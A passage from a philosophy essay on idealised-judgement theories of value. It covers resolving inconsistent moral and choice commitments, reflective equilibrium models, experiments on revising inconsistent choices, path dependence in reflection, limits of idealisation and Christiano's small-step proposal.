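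Perhaps Giovanni need not give up any claim and should only become less sure. At most two of the three claims can be true, so if his confidences are probabilities, their sum cannot exceed 2. They add up to 2.45, 0.45 too much. He could take 0.15 from each, leaving 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and would still think each claim more likely true than false. He could also take the whole 0.45 from (b) or from (c). The probability calculus allows all three repairs.

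This approach faces a further difficulty on the fixing reading, where the idealised judge's response makes (b) true or false. A probability is normally the probability that something is true, so Giovanni's 0.80 could be his confidence that his idealised self would accept (b). But what his idealised self would accept depends on the rule for resolving conflicts, which the theorist is still trying to choose.

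### Reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers would look for a principle that explains Giovanni's judgements and see what else it implies, rather than cross out the lowest number. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace this method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it to justify rules of inference. Rawls brought it into ethics and named it *reflective equilibrium*. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, a person starts with her initial commitments on a subject and tries to systematise them in a theory. Where the commitments and the theory conflict, she adjusts one or the other, repeating this until they fit.

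In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls excluded from the process judgements that a person makes hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when he stands to gain from the answer. The last condition counts against (b), since Giovanni would like the suit, but it would also disqualify many sound judgements about what people may keep for themselves. Rawls also distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which a person only removes inconsistencies from his own views, from a wide one, in which he has considered rival theories and the arguments for them.

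Giovanni could begin with the principle that one must prevent a death whenever doing so requires only a small sacrifice, which explains (a) but conflicts with (b). He could limit the principle to people he meets face to face, which would let him keep (b), and then test the limit on a new case. Suppose he sees on a screen that a child is drowning a thousand miles away, and he can save the child by pressing a button that opens a sluice gate but ruins his suit. If he thinks he must press it, the limit looks wrong. He could then drop the limit or look for some other difference, such as the fact that many other people could help the distant child.

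Making principles and judgements fit each other describes moral thinking much better than either numerical rule does, but it is not obviously a better way to fix a reference value. The instruction to make them fit does not specify which to change when a principle and a judgement conflict, so Giovanni has to decide each time.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different objection in 2010, that a person could follow the method faultlessly and still reach an absurd morality. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He holds this judgement calmly and firmly, and he can fit his other views around it. If the method accepts whatever judgements a person firmly holds, it gives him no reason to abandon this one. The theorist could instead admit only the judgements that a person is justified in holding, but deciding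 which ones those are is most of the interesting work, and she would have to do it before the balancing starts.

Someone who believes in independent moral facts would say that this man's judgement is false, even though it is consistent with his other views. On the fixing reading, he has made no mistake by the standard of his idealised self. A defender might reply that nobody like this exists, and that actual people who think calmly about killing will reject his judgement. That is probably true, but it makes the method's good results depend on what people happen to start with. To exclude the judgement even for this imaginary man, a defender needs a reason other than inconsistency, since the man's views are consistent.

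### A formula for the balance

It is possible to make the trade-offs explicit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which a person has a set of commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. Let C₀ be her starting commitments, C her present ones and T her theory. The model scores a pair of commitments and theory by a weighted sum:

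Z(C, T) = α₁ · A(C, T) + α₂ · S(T) + α₃ · F(C, C₀).

A is *account*, which is high when the theory implies the commitments she has and little that she rejects. S is *systematicity*, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. F is *faithfulness*, which falls as she abandons her initial commitments. The three weights add up to 1.

A person making her judgements consistent alternates between two steps. She first holds her commitments fixed and looks for the theory that does best on account and systematicity. Then she holds that theory fixed and looks for the commitments that do best on account and faithfulness. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything. According to *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary by Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, the process always reaches such a point in the group's model.

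To see what the weights do, suppose that Giovanni has ten relevant commitments, including (b) and three others like it, about a piano, a holiday and a wedding. A simple theory on which he must prevent deaths at small cost would make him give up all four, so he keeps six out of ten. A more complicated theory with an exception for distant people would make him give up only (c), so he keeps nine. With invented but reasonable scores, the two outcomes compare as follows:

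| What he gives up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) and three like it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.88** | 0.82 |
| (c) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | **0.86** |

He should give up the suit if the weight on faithfulness is less than four thirds of the weight on systematicity, and he may keep it if the weight is greater than that. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories by pointing out that such theories have often predicted well. On the fixing reading, a simple moral theory has nothing to predict, so somebody has to set the weight on other grounds.

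The result also depends on how Giovanni counts his commitments, even if his opinions stay the same. If he treats the suit, the piano, the holiday and the wedding as a single commitment about luxuries, he has seven commitments and must give up one under either theory. The theories are then equally faithful, so the simple theory wins whenever systematicity has any weight.

The process always stops, but it may stop in different places. In 2023, Andreas Freivogel ran simulations with the model and found that it brought differing views closer together but did not produce unique results. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) continues the numerical testing with models based on the original. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) uses its own model to study a whole community. Every agent in the community is guaranteed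 to reach an equilibrium and deliberates under many constraints, yet the community seldom settles on a small number of equilibria.

These results concern artificial agents and abstract sentences, and real people may have more in common than a simulated population. They do show that making everyone's judgements coherent doesn't guarantee agreement. This matters more to a theory like Firth's, which needs all ideal observers to agree, than to a theory of well-being, where Giovanni and his sister may properly end with different answers.

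### What people do when they see the conflict

A theorist could avoid setting weights by letting the person decide. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up (c) if he had to give up one of the three claims. On this approach, resolving his conflict just means giving up (c). Economists have tried something similar with choices between gambles, where they can show people exactly how their choices conflict.

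The most famous person to revise his choices was Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais invited him over lunch to choose between some gambles. In the version that Savage published, one of a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize in dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
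| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people share these preferences, because Gamble 1 makes them certain of a fortune, while Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly the same chance of winning and Gamble 4 has the larger prize. But Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. With the column for those tickets covered, the two choices are identical. One of Savage's own axioms, which rests on what he called the *sure-thing principle*, therefore requires anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to prefer Gamble 3 as well.

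After looking at the gambles in this way, Savage came to prefer Gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error, though he admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, argue that this was genuine reasoning about the gambles themselves, not reasoning from the premise that rationality required him to obey the axiom. But he could equally have obeyed the axiom by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

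In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 subjects hypothetical choices of this kind. Subjects who had violated the principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everybody then chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

This was weak evidence, because the study had only 29 subjects and no money was at stake, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result in a paid experiment with 147 subjects. Sixty subjects at first violated the principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading the argument in its favour. But 33 of the 87 who had at first obeyed it violated it after reading the opposing argument, so the number of violators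 rose from 60 to 61. If changing a choice after reflection shows that the earlier choice was a mistake, then about as many people were mistaken in obeying the principle as in violating it.

### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to let people revise inconsistent choices without hearing arguments from the experimenter. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six abstract rules of choice. One was transitivity, which says that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Subjects could endorse each rule by having the experimenters apply it for them, or they could make the relevant choice themselves. Then they chose between lotteries that had led people in earlier studies to break the rules. Finally, a screen showed them each case in which they had broken a rule they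 had endorsed. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was. The experimenters paid them for one randomly picked decision, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

About 85% of subjects endorsed each rule, but those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. In 47% of the 468 violations of endorsed rules, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule. They left the conflict unresolved in 37% and made some other change in the remaining few.

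Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether subjects had changed their choices just to please the experimenters or because they like following rules. They offered subjects the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of subjects endorsed these opposite rules. When those subjects then made choices that broke the rules, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their lottery choices in 20%, so on the whole people were not just following any rule they were shown.

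The evidence is weaker for some of the rules. Subjects changed their lotteries in 66% of violations of transitivity, but in only 34% of violations of independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. In an online study of 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence and its opposite. Participants changed their lotteries in 31% of violations of each rule, and they dropped the two rules at similar rates. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier decisions online. They may be right, but these revisions are still poor evidence that people see the point of independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people treat violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for a rule about irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks an option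 from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design had made the rules look too good, because almost any rule seems sensible next to an absurd opposite and the abstract presentation gave subjects no hint of why they might want to break one. They left out the absurd rules and showed 237 subjects how the prizes in each pair of lotteries lined up, so that subjects could see when they might regret a choice. They also let everyone revise, including people who had never endorsed the rule. About a quarter of the recorded behaviour could be clearly classed as either a mistake or an intentional violation. Of that quarter, about 70% was intentional, meaning that subjects kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it at the end.

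The experiments address slightly different questions, so their percentages can differ without contradicting each other. They all show that many people revise their judgements when they see a conflict, and that how many revise, and in which direction, depends on the rule, the display and the arguments they have read.

### What a revision shows

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood what the rule and her choices imply. This is a small idealised-judgement account, with a single piece of information and a short process. By this definition, a subject who changes her lottery choices was mistaken. Her revision is also better evidence about what she wants than an economist's opinion that she ought to be consistent, because she could have dropped the rule instead.

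It is much less clear that her new choice was already correct before she made it. Take a person who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Dietrich and colleagues point out that at least one of these choices has to change if her preferences are to be transitive, but that the conflict does not show which. To call one of them the error, an economist would have to find a fault in how she formed that preference, such as a lapse of attention. Three people could start with this cycle and each reverse a different choice. All three would count as having corrected a mistake and would end up with different favourites.

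The subjects who left their conflicts unresolved are also a problem for an account that relies on voluntary revision. Some were probably tired. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged subjects a dollar for making a choice themselves, so that more of them endorsed rules and faced more revisions, the subjects left 33% of first conflicts unresolved and 65% of last ones. But others may have left conflicts unresolved deliberately. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention the view of Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can reasonably like a rule in general, dislike what it implies in a particular case, and keep both attitudes. For such a person, the experiment yields no reference value. A theorist could stipulate that the person's idealised self would keep revising until she resolved the conflict, but the experiment gives no evidence of how she would resolve it.

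### The rational agent inside

Many economists interpret such revisions more ambitiously. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, as making people better off "as judged by themselves". Dietrich and colleagues explain that this argument relies on *latent preferences*, the consistent preferences a person would reveal if inattention, ignorance, limited reasoning and weak self-control did not interfere. If people have latent preferences, the right way to resolve an inconsistency is to uncover the preference they already had.

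In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that psychology gives us no reason to believe that people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. They described economists who assume such preferences as picturing an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Her choices depend on something that seems irrelevant to her welfare, so on the economists' view at least one of them must be an error. But even with perfect attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control, she may know what both would taste like and do to her health, and still feel more like eating whichever she sees first. She would then have made no mistake in reasoning that we could correct to find out what she "really" prefers.

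This is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to find the idealised judge already present in the actual one. It shows that removing mistakes need not produce consistent preferences, so consistency has to come from somewhere else. Some people do have settled preferences beneath their mistakes. Williams's drinker, for example, wants gin throughout.

Daniel Hausman replied that economists can try to correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. They may only want better evidence about what would benefit someone, and a choice made in ignorance or haste is often poor evidence. This reply works well on the tracking reading, where there is something for the choices to be evidence of. A defender of the fixing reading needs a different reply. She can say that the idealising process constructs a consistent set of preferences from inconsistent materials, so it is no objection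 that nobody can find those preferences, or an idealised judge, inside the customer beforehand.

The constructive reply is a good one, but a theorist who gives it can no longer tell the customer that she wanted fruit all along. The theorist has to say that the customer would want fruit after a certain process of making her consistent, and the customer may ask why the theorist uses that process rather than one that would have left her wanting cake.

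### The case for consistency

Giovanni may also ask why he should be consistent at all. He cares about the drowning child, about being allowed to buy nice clothes and about treating like cases alike, so consistency could be just one of the things he values. Carlsmith asks why it should be able to eliminate other values completely instead of being weighed against them, though he thinks much more can be said in its favour.

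One argument is that, on the fixing reading, (a), (b) and (c) would all be true if Giovanni's idealised self accepted them, and they cannot all be true. The theorist therefore has to keep contradictions out of the idealised judge's verdicts. She could do this without making him choose between the claims, by saying that a claim is true for Giovanni only if his idealised self accepts it without conflict. But (b) would then be neither correct nor mistaken, which leaves the judgement Giovanni was wondering about without a reference value.

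A more practical argument for consistency is that inconsistent people defeat their own purposes. Carlsmith's example is Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for any exchange she prefers. She swaps it for a ticket to San Francisco, then one to New York, then one to Los Angeles. She now has the ticket she started with and $30 less, and she loses another $30 each time she repeats the cycle.

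This *money pump* argument has the advantage of not assuming any independent fact about which city is best. Francene would rather have a ticket to Los Angeles and her $30 than the ticket alone, so the result is bad by her own standards. Jurjako's argument about people who reject the necessary means to their ends has the same advantage.

Critics reply that Francene can protect herself more easily. She could notice what the trader is doing and refuse the third exchange, or decide never to trade holidays with strangers. Few people meet a trader who knows their preferences so well. These replies limit the argument but do not defeat it. If she refuses the third exchange because she foresees the loss, she keeps New York while preferring Los Angeles, so she is not acting on one of her three preferences. And when all three tickets are offered at the same price, she still has to pick a city, and she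 will prefer another one whichever she picks.

Nobody can use Giovanni's three beliefs to pump money out of him in quite this way, but something similar could happen. A fundraiser who first brings up the pond might get him to donate the price of the suit. The next day, a tailor who first brings up what a man may do with his own earnings might sell him a suit. If he never resolves the conflict, his conduct depends on who speaks to him first, which he probably wouldn't want on reflection. This seems to be his best reason to care about consistency, because it appeals to his wish to act on his own views rather than to a love of tidiness.

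But he would also be consistent if he gave up (a), kept the other two claims and walked past the pond. Most people would much rather he stayed inconsistent and saved the child. Theorists who agree cannot treat consistency as the only thing that matters in resolving the conflict, and will want his confidence in (a) to count for a great deal.

The money pump doesn't show which preference to change either. Carlsmith supposes that Francene would end up ranking New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last, which means reversing her preference for Los Angeles over New York. Reversing either of her other two preferences would protect her from the trader just as well, so wanting to avoid losing money doesn't help her decide where to go.

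## The order of the steps and the point at which they end

A theorist who has decided what the judge should learn and how she should resolve conflicts still has to specify the order of the steps, because what a person encounters first can affect how she responds to what comes later. Carlsmith describes somebody who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had first read Seneca twenty years later, in a hospital waiting room, he might have drawn different lessons. An idealising process is *path dependent* if taking the same steps in a different order can lead to a different end point.

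### A winter and a summer

Suppose a man who is thinking of moving to a village rates life there at 70 out of 100. In the idealising process, he spends a winter there, which moves his rating towards 40, and a summer, which moves it towards 100. Whichever season comes first moves his rating 60% of the way from its current value to that season's figure, while the second moves it only 20% of the way.

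If he starts with winter, he drops 60% of the 30 points between 70 and 40, to 52. Summer then closes 20% of the 48 points between 52 and 100, raising him to 61.6. If he starts with summer, he rises to 88 and then falls to 78.4.

| Process | Start | After one season | After both | His present 70 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, then summer | 70 | 52 | **61.6** | 8.4 too high |
| Summer, then winter | 70 | 88 | **78.4** | 8.4 too low |
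| Average of 70, 40 and 100 | – | – | **70** | correct |

He experiences the same two seasons in each of the first two rows, so a theorist who asks only that he experience village life in both seasons has not said whether he overrates or underrates it. If she averages his present rating with the two ratings that the seasons pull him towards, his present rating is correct.

The source of the difference is easier to see in general terms. Let r₀ be his present rating, a the rating that the first season pulls towards, b the rating that the second pulls towards, and p and q the fractions of the gap that they close. He ends at

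r₂ = (1 − p)(1 − q) · r₀ + p(1 − q) · a + q · b.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first season has a weight of 0.48 and the second a weight of 0.20. The order makes no difference only if these weights are equal, which requires p(1 − q) = q. The order can still matter when both seasons close the same fraction of the gap. If each closed 60%, he would end at 80.8 with winter first and at 59.2 with summer first, because the later season would now have the greater influence. Averaging meets the condition because it is equivalent to closing half the gap in the first season and a third in the second.

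These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has shown that people's ratings move by fixed percentages, and a real person might well reach the same final rating in either order. But the idea of full information does not guarantee this, so a theorist who needs the order not to matter has to state and defend that as a further assumption.

A theorist could defend the claim that order makes no difference for beliefs about ordinary facts. Someone who updates her probabilities in the standard way, by conditioning on what she learns, ends up with the same probabilities whichever of two facts she learns first. There is no similar theorem about coming to like a village. Sobel's amnesia model might help a little, since a man who had forgotten his winter in the village could not let it affect how he experienced the summer there. But once he regained both memories, he would still have to go over them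 in some order.

Requiring that the order make no difference does not determine the result either. In this example, every rule of the same form that meets this requirement gives 70, but only because 40 and 100 are equally far from 70. If summer pulled him towards 90 instead, averaging would give 66.7, while a rule by which the first season closes 60% of the gap and the second closes 37.5% would give 66.25.

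### Accepting one claim after another

In the village, the man's attitudes change as he goes along, but order can also matter when a person's inclinations stay the same. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004), List worked out when this happens for someone who considers a set of connected claims one at a time.

The person starts with a disposition to accept or not accept each claim, considered by itself. When a claim comes up, she checks it against those she has already accepted. If they imply the new claim or its negation, she accepts what they imply, whatever her disposition. Otherwise she follows her disposition. List calls this the *priority-to-the-past* rule, because earlier decisions constrain later ones.

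His example is a man who is inclined to accept all five of these claims:

- **P:** School leavers should be able to choose for themselves what to do with their lives.
- **Q:** Making young people do national service cuts youth crime.
- **R:** Compulsory national service is justifiable.
- **If P, then not R.**
- **If Q, then R.**

Suppose he begins with young people's freedom. He accepts P and "if P, then not R", so he has to reject R. He then accepts Q, and so has to reject "if Q, then R". If he begins with crime instead, he accepts Q and "if Q, then R", and therefore R. He then accepts "if P, then not R", and so has to reject P. He makes no logical mistake in either order, but he ends up opposing national service in the first and supporting it in the second.

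List proves that taking the steps in different orders can lead to contradictory verdicts on a claim if and only if the person's initial dispositions are inconsistent with respect to that claim. Her dispositions are inconsistent in this sense when one consistent set of claims she is inclined to accept implies the claim and another consistent set implies its negation. This can be true even if she never accepts a claim together with its own negation. If her dispositions are consistent but she has not drawn all their consequences, one order may still lead her to accept a claim that another order leaves undecided.

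By the theorem, order can affect only people with conflicts to resolve, and they are the people who need an idealising process to make their views consistent. A perfectly consistent person who has drawn all the consequences of her views is unaffected. Giovanni, with his drowning child and his expensive suit, is an example of someone whom order can affect. Any two of his three claims exclude the third, so under this rule he always gives up whichever claim he considers last, regardless of how confident he is in each. Each claim comes last in two of the six possible orders.

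A theorist can avoid this by choosing another rule for resolving conflicts. If Giovanni gives up the claim he is least sure of, and his confidences stay fixed while he thinks, the order no longer matters, but the theorist then has to defend that rule. She could also keep List's rule and say that the order represents importance, not time, so that the weightiest claims come first. List allows this interpretation, and it is often natural, as when a court treats a constitution as prior to an ordinary statute. But to put P before Q, she has to judge that young people's freedom matters more than the reduction in crime, which is something the idealised judge was supposed to tell her.

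List also points out that whoever sets the order can influence the outcome without changing anyone's attitudes. The person who draws up a parliament's agenda has this power, and so does the theorist who orders the steps of an idealising process, even if she never adds a false claim or a bad argument.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Something like this may already happen in ordinary judgement. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the model to *framing effects*, in which people choose differently between the same options depending on how they are described. They suggest that a description can affect which considerations a person takes up first. If her dispositions contain a hidden inconsistency, the order of those considerations can then determine what she chooses.

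Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether order matters less to people who have thought hard about a subject. They compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 academics who had graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant read two stories, in random order, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In *Switch*, somebody saves the five by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other story, somebody saves them either by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path (*Push*) or by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path (*Drop*). Participants rated each act from 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad.

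Participants who read Switch first gave it 3.2 on average, while those who read it second gave it 4.2. Since 4 meant neither good nor bad, the average rating was mildly good in one order and very slightly bad in the other. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. So order affected whether people saw any moral difference between the stories. When Switch came first, 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

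The philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else, including those who said they were experts on these very cases and those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Specialists in ethics showed a larger shift than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that studying ethics makes people more susceptible.

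Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect, by making them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and telling them to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 for the others. The extra thought changed their judgements, since 39% of them rated the two stories alike, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order.

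This is good evidence against assuming that an expert who pauses to think will escape the influence of order. It is much weaker evidence about idealised judges, who may reflect for far longer than a minute and a half. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that their result surprised them, and that they are still inclined to think order would have little influence on people with enough expertise. Their results for general principles were more mixed. In 2012 they had found that order affected whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2015 they found no detectable difference, with 59% endorsing it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. But philosophers' views of another principle, about harming people face to face, did vary with whether they had read Push or Drop. This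 weakens the case for having the judge start from principles on the grounds that they could be steadier than her reactions to cases.

Suppose a philosopher learns that she would have rated Switch at 3 in one order and at 4 in the other. She may well agree that order should not make a difference, but that does not tell her which rating to keep. On the tracking reading, there is a fact about how bad it is to divert the boxcar, and one order may bring people closer to it. For instance, considering Push first may remind them that the man on the sidetrack is a person too. On the fixing reading, no such fact decides between the orders. A theorist who appeals to more reflection is predicting that the two ratings would eventually match, and needs a reason to expect that.

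### A thousand years or a billion

Reflection must also end somewhere to produce a verdict. Carlsmith considers a theory that equates what is valuable for him with whatever he would want if ten copies of him thought about it for a thousand years. The copies may take a step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. He wonders why the theory shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers, and is reminded of a game in which players try to name the largest number.

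If ten copies check a step, and ten more check each of those copies, the sixth layer contains a million copies whose own reasoning nobody has checked. If there is always another layer, nobody ever takes a step, because each copy is waiting for approval from the next layer.

On the tracking reading, this would be an ordinary problem about effort. People stop measuring a table when more accuracy is not worth the trouble, and the table has a length whether or not they have found it exactly. On the fixing reading, the stopping point is part of what makes an answer right. If the copies would say 64 after a thousand years and 58 after two thousand, the theorist can say that the longer process gives 58 and that she has some reason to prefer longer processes, but not that 58 is closer to the truth.

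Extra copies can also bring back the problem of order. List imagines a government of three ministers who all oppose higher taxes. Each wants to spend more on two out of education, health care and defence, but no two choose the same pair. They agree that spending more on all three would require a tax rise. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health care, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on spending first, a majority approves each increase, and they have to accept a tax rise that none of them wants. This happens even though each minister's views are consistent. Suppose a group combines its members' views one proposition at a time, gives all members equal weight, and lets earlier decisions bind later ones. List proves that if members may hold any consistent and complete views, and the group must reach a decision on every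 proposition, no voting rule can guarantee that order will never matter. Ten copies who had reflected separately for a thousand years could easily disagree in this way.

The simplest response is to set a limit, say ten copies and a thousand years, and accept whatever the copies think when the time is up. This gives an answer as long as the rest of the process is definite and the judge has a response to report then. But the limit has the same weakness as the holding time in the Rockwell test, since another committee could have chosen a different number. Practical deadlines do not help much. If the woman with the job offer has to reply by Friday, the deadline gives her a reason to decide by then, but not a reason to treat her opinion on Friday as the standard for judging her earlier ones.

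A theorist could instead let the process run until nothing changes. This gives an answer only if the judge reaches a state that further steps would not change, and the theorist must say which further steps count. A judge may hold the same view for fifty years because she has considered everything, or because she has not yet met the argument that would move her. Carlsmith mentions people who would gladly lock in their present beliefs and never look at anything that might disturb them. If only the steps they prefer count, these people reach the end at once, and the account makes all their present judgements correct.

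Requiring only that changes become small does not solve this. Suppose the process ends as soon as the judge's rating moves by less than a point in a year. If her rating falls by half a point every year, the process would end after the first year, even though her rating would fall by 20 points if the process continued for forty years.

The most ambitious proposal is to take the limit of the judge's ratings. Let rₙ be her rating after n stages. The sequence has a limit L if, for any positive margin, however small, there is a stage after which every rating stays within that margin of L. The limit can exist even if her rating never stops changing. If rₙ = 60 + 10/n, she gives 70, then 65, then 63.3, and her ratings approach 60 without reaching it. The limit is therefore 60, although a process that ended only when her rating stopped changing would never end.

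But a sequence need not have a limit. Suppose the man in the village goes on living through winters and summers in turn, and each new season closes 60% of the gap, no matter how many he has known. Starting with winter, his ratings run

70, 52, 80.8, 56.3, 82.5, 57.0, 82.8, …

His ratings soon alternate between about 57.1 and 82.9, and will do so however long he lives. A theorist therefore can't define his good as the rating he would give in the limit of reflection, because there is no such rating. She could instead use the average over time, which approaches 70, but he does not give that rating after any season.

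For a limit to exist in this example, the influence of each new season has to shrink. If it shrinks quickly, the early seasons can determine the result. In the original pattern, the first season closes 60% of the gap and the next closes 20%. If every later season also closes a third of the fraction that the previous one closed, his ratings settle at about 61.0 when he begins with winter and 79.0 when he begins with summer. So a limit can exist and still depend on the order.

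Carlsmith's theory allows for more copies, more years and more layers, so the limit can also depend on which of these grows first. Suppose, for illustration, that n copies thinking for t years would give a rating of 100 · n/(n + t). The rating falls towards 0 if the number of copies is fixed and the years increase, but rises towards 100 if the years are fixed and the number of copies increases. "The limit of reflection" then picks out no particular number until somebody specifies which limit to take first. Carlsmith notes that everything might converge in the end, whatever process one chose, and that this would be convenient. This is possible, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect it.

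### Steps that each judge approves

Replying to Carlsmith, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could avoid choosing a whole idealising process in advance by taking very small steps, with each judge approving the next. For example, a tired woman can approve of a version of herself who has slept. The rested woman can approve of reading the contract and talking to people who have taken similar jobs, and the better-informed woman can decide what to do after that. Each judge needs to trust only someone very like herself, rather than a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, and she may understand that person's remaining faults better than her predecessors did.

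Idealising in small steps is hard to fault as practical advice. It is also better than asking only whether the final judge approves of the process that produced her, since that test is too easy to pass. Whether small steps can supply a reference value depends on whether the first judge's approval carries over to the last judge.

Approval is not transitive, so the first judge in an idealising process may reject the last even if each judge approves of the next. Suppose a woman gives 20% of her income to charity and thinks that giving nothing would be disgraceful. She is willing to trust a slightly more reflective version of herself who would give 19.5%, since half a percentage point is well within the range of reasonable disagreement. That version trusts one who would give 19%, for the same reason. After forty steps, the process arrives at a version who gives nothing, and the original woman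 would be appalled by her.

A defender can reply that a sensible judge looks more than one step ahead. If the first woman could see where the series was leading, she would refuse at the start, or at least when the figure fell to 15%. We could therefore require each new judge to be approved by the first judge as well as by her immediate predecessor. This would prevent the drift and protect the woman's generosity, but it would give a veto to the least reflective judge in the series. The veto would also protect the prejudice of Shemmer's homophobic man. He would think that the version of himself who has come to respect gay people had lost his mind, and he could block him.

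The first judge could perhaps approve of a kind of step without approving of its result. A student who begins a mathematics degree trusts her teachers to lead her to theorems she cannot yet understand and might now find incredible. She has good reason to, because other people can check the proofs. The woman who gives to charity could similarly agree in advance to any step that removes tiredness, ignorance or haste. If all forty of her steps had been of this kind, she would find it harder to dismiss the result. But she would need a way to tell whether the thirtieth step had removed a fault or had only made her a little meaner, and her later selves might disagree with her about which it had done.

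Christiano does not claim that small steps settle these matters. He thinks the simple version soon loses its value, once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent faults in their situation, and that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements. The order of small steps matters too, because early ones can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. If the woman with the job offer spends her first free month with her family, the judge who approves the next step may be more inclined to stay at home than if she had spent it reading about the city.

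Christiano had earlier tried to be much more exact. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) sets out a precise goal of the sort one might give to an AI system. He believed it was the first such goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. Avoiding obvious disaster is a more modest aim than finding a reference value, because many different series of small steps might avoid disaster and still end with judges who disagree about whether the woman should take the job.

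## Who decides which idealising process is the right one

Somebody has to decide how long the woman with the job offer should reflect, in what order she should learn things, and which of her wishes gives way when two conflict. These decisions could easily move her reference value by twenty points, so a theorist who makes them without a reason is just picking the number. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for such a reason and finds problems with all of them. A process might be right whatever the woman thinks of it, or because she favours it now, or because she would favour it once idealised.

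### A process that is right for everyone

Giving the judge full information is the best candidate for an idealising process that is right regardless of anyone's attitudes. One argument for it is Sobel's rationale that information shows her what the options are really like. Carlsmith adds that if there are no independent facts about value, someone who knows every other fact has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to wait for more information before deciding.

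This is a good reason to think that informing a person has a natural end, but a weaker reason to impose that end on everyone. Some people would gladly keep their present beliefs permanently, and a theorist who insists that their fully informed selves speak for them cannot point to anything in those people that supports her claim.

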